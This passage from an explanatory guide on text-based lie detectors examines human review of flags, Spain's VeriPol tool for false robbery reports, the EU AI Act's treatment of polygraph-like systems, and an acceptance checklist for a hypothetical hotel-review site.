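Vendors often respond to worries about false alarms by promising that a person will check every flag. Unaided people judge lies at about chance level, so how much this helps depends on what the person checks. The table shows the results of applying four kinds of human check to the 1,350 flags on SAE reviews, assuming that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

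| Review | Fakes still flagged | Honest reviews still flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Reading the text, 50% accurate | 200 | 475 | 30% |
| Reading the text, 55% accurate | 220 | 428 | 34% |
| Checking booking records | 360 | 48 | 88% |

A reviewer who guesses clears half the flagged honest writers but also half the fakes, so the remaining flags are no more likely to be correct. The last row assumes the records confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. Those figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer needs evidence from outside the text.

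Loconte and colleagues summarise experiments in which people who could override an otherwise accurate detector tended to make its results worse, while under other conditions people relied too heavily on a program's advice. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence before seeing the score and record what they found. Mixing some unflagged texts into the queue, without marking them, makes it harder for reviewers to assume that every writer is a suspect. The site can also use these texts to measure how often its reviewers accuse honest people.

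### VeriPol and false robbery reports

Spain's National Police used a text-based detector called VeriPol to look for false robbery reports. Inventing a crime is an offence in Spain. Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* reported that the tool had helped detect false reports that led to several suspects' detention.

Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018), in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, trained a program on 534 true and 588 false robbery reports from 2015. One experienced officer labelled the reports over two years and discarded many he was unsure about. The program counts words and grammatical features and combines them by logistic regression. It was 91.5% accurate when the researchers tested it on each report after training it on all the others. It flagged 52 of the true reports as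 false, a false positive rate of 9.7%, and caught 92.7% of the false ones.

Live reports include the doubtful cases that the officer discarded, so accuracy in a police station would probably be lower. The test may also have inflated the measured accuracy. The settings for two of the comparison models imply a single list of 160 features, which suggests that the researchers selected features once, using every report. If so, the program classified each report using features chosen partly on the basis of that same report.

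Two other officers classified 659 of the reports from the text alone and were 76% and 73% accurate, compared with 93% for VeriPol. They wrongly flagged 37% and 61% of the true reports as false. But accuracy here means agreement with the officer who labelled the data, and only VeriPol had trained on his labels. Its higher score could therefore reflect better lie detection, a closer match to one officer's judgements, or both.

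The chance that a VeriPol flag was correct also depended on the share of reports that were false, which nobody knew. Police had proved only 3.98% of the 2015 robbery reports false, but most robbery cases remained unsolved. The researchers took a rough estimate of 57% from the police department that had been most successful at exposing false reports. With VeriPol's published error rates, about 28% of its flags would be correct if the true share were 3.98%, and about 93% if it were 57%.

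In June 2017, police piloted VeriPol for one week in Murcia and one in Málaga. Of the complainants they interrogated after a high score, 83.5% confessed to lying. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as the minimum share of flags that were correct, since some liars may not have confessed. That holds only if every confession was true and the officers interrogated everyone the program flagged, or a fair sample of them. The police closed far more cases than in an average June, but they also had visiting experts and searched all the open robbery cases from 2017. Without interrogations of people whose reports had low scores, we can't tell how much the software contributed. The paper's text also gives the number of closed cases as 64, while its table gives 80.

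VeriPol analyzed police officers' paraphrases of what complainants said, written in the register of a police report. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues describe the reports as facts that an officer collected and wrote down after questioning the victim. An officer interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector while efficacy is unclear* said that they never transcribe a complainant word for word and have to start most sentences with "that". Officers' training for VeriPol included lessons in writing text that the software could process.

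This undermines any claim that the program detected traces of lying in a person's language. It treated a high proportion of the word "disregard" as a sign of falsehood, but the word came from a standard legal warning in every report. The word makes up a larger share of a short report, so the program was partly measuring length. An officer who typed a brief summary could make an honest victim look more suspicious. An officer who already doubted the victim might also have asked fewer questions, and the program's score would then have reflected that doubt.

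Some cues also counted against honest victims of particular crimes. A victim attacked from behind by a robber in a motorcycle helmet can't describe the robber's face, yet "behind", "helmet" and negations, as in "could not see", all raised the score. To test how much the wording mattered, the police could have had two officers write up the same recorded interview and compared the results. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report no such test.

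No one has published VeriPol's error rates by dialect. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), a team of lawyers and mathematicians warns of possible bias against people with a weaker command of Spanish or a dialect unlike that of the training reports. The team had no data to measure it. Because officers rewrote the statements, any such bias would depend on how they rendered each person's speech.

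Police ran about 84,000 complaints through VeriPol in its first two years. In 2019 they processed 49,702 and, using other evidence as well, judged 2,338 (4.7%) to be false. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that the program flagged about one complaint in 20. That doesn't fit the published error rates, because a false positive rate of 9.7% would produce nearly twice as many flags even if every complainant were honest. The police may have raised the threshold, or the source may have meant the 4.7% that police judged false. By then, police were also using the program on reports of pickpocketing and purse snatching, although it was trained on robbery reports.

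Police use of Veripol had fallen to 3,762 complaints by 2022, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025). The Interior Ministry told Civio that the police stopped using the program on 21 October 2024 because it lacked validity in judicial proceedings. This is a legal reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that anyone had measured a high error rate. The assessment by Martínez Garay's team doesn't appear to be the stated cause. Civio dates it to late September 2024, but the publisher of the English edition, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), gives 23 October, two days after use ended.

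Outsiders still can't check how VeriPol performed. Civio asked for technical information, and Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide it, but the ministry sent only links to press releases. Before launching a detector, a buyer should get the right to audit it, because an organisation that already relies on a detector has little reason to help critics test it.

### The EU AI Act

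The European Union's AI Act treats polygraphs as high-risk systems rather than banning them. Civio notes that this classification brings stricter requirements for review, updating and transparency. Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" twice, once for law enforcement and once for migration, asylum and border control. Both entries cover use by or on behalf of public authorities, so they don't apply to a hotel site that filters its own reviews.

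The Act doesn't say whether a program that reads only text is a "similar tool". VeriPol, like a polygraph, was meant to help an official decide whether someone is lying. A police force or border agency should therefore assume the entry covers such a program unless a regulator says otherwise. Martínez Garay's team thinks VeriPol meets the Act's definition of AI, which they read as requiring a system to adapt after launch. The definition says only that a system "may" adapt, so a vendor shouldn't expect to avoid the Act by freezing its model. Amendments in 2026 changed when the high-risk duties begin to apply, so a public buyer should check the date in the current text.

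### An acceptance checklist

An organisation should write down its conditions for using a detector before launch, while it can still decide not to use it. The entries below are for the hypothetical review site, which has raised its threshold for everyone and retested the detector on new reviews. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Exact version, threshold and any instruction to a language model, with no changes since the test |
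| Population tested | Hotel reviews in English of 50 to 300 words: 1,000 from confirmed guests and 200 known commercial fakes in each group, in original and reworded form |
| Outside the test | All other registers and languages, which get no verdict |
| Results for SAE | Recall 72% (66% to 79%); FPR 6% (5% to 8%) |
| Results for the dialect | Recall 61% (54% to 68%); FPR 10% (8% to 12%) |
| Effect of a flag | Staff check the booking record and ask the writer for proof of the stay; they never remove a review because of its score alone |
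| Withdraw if | The FPR in either group exceeds 12% in a quarterly sample of honest reviews; booking records support fewer than one flag in five; or the vendor changes the detector without a new test |
| Who decides | A named manager who can switch the detector off the same day and has no sales target that depends on it |
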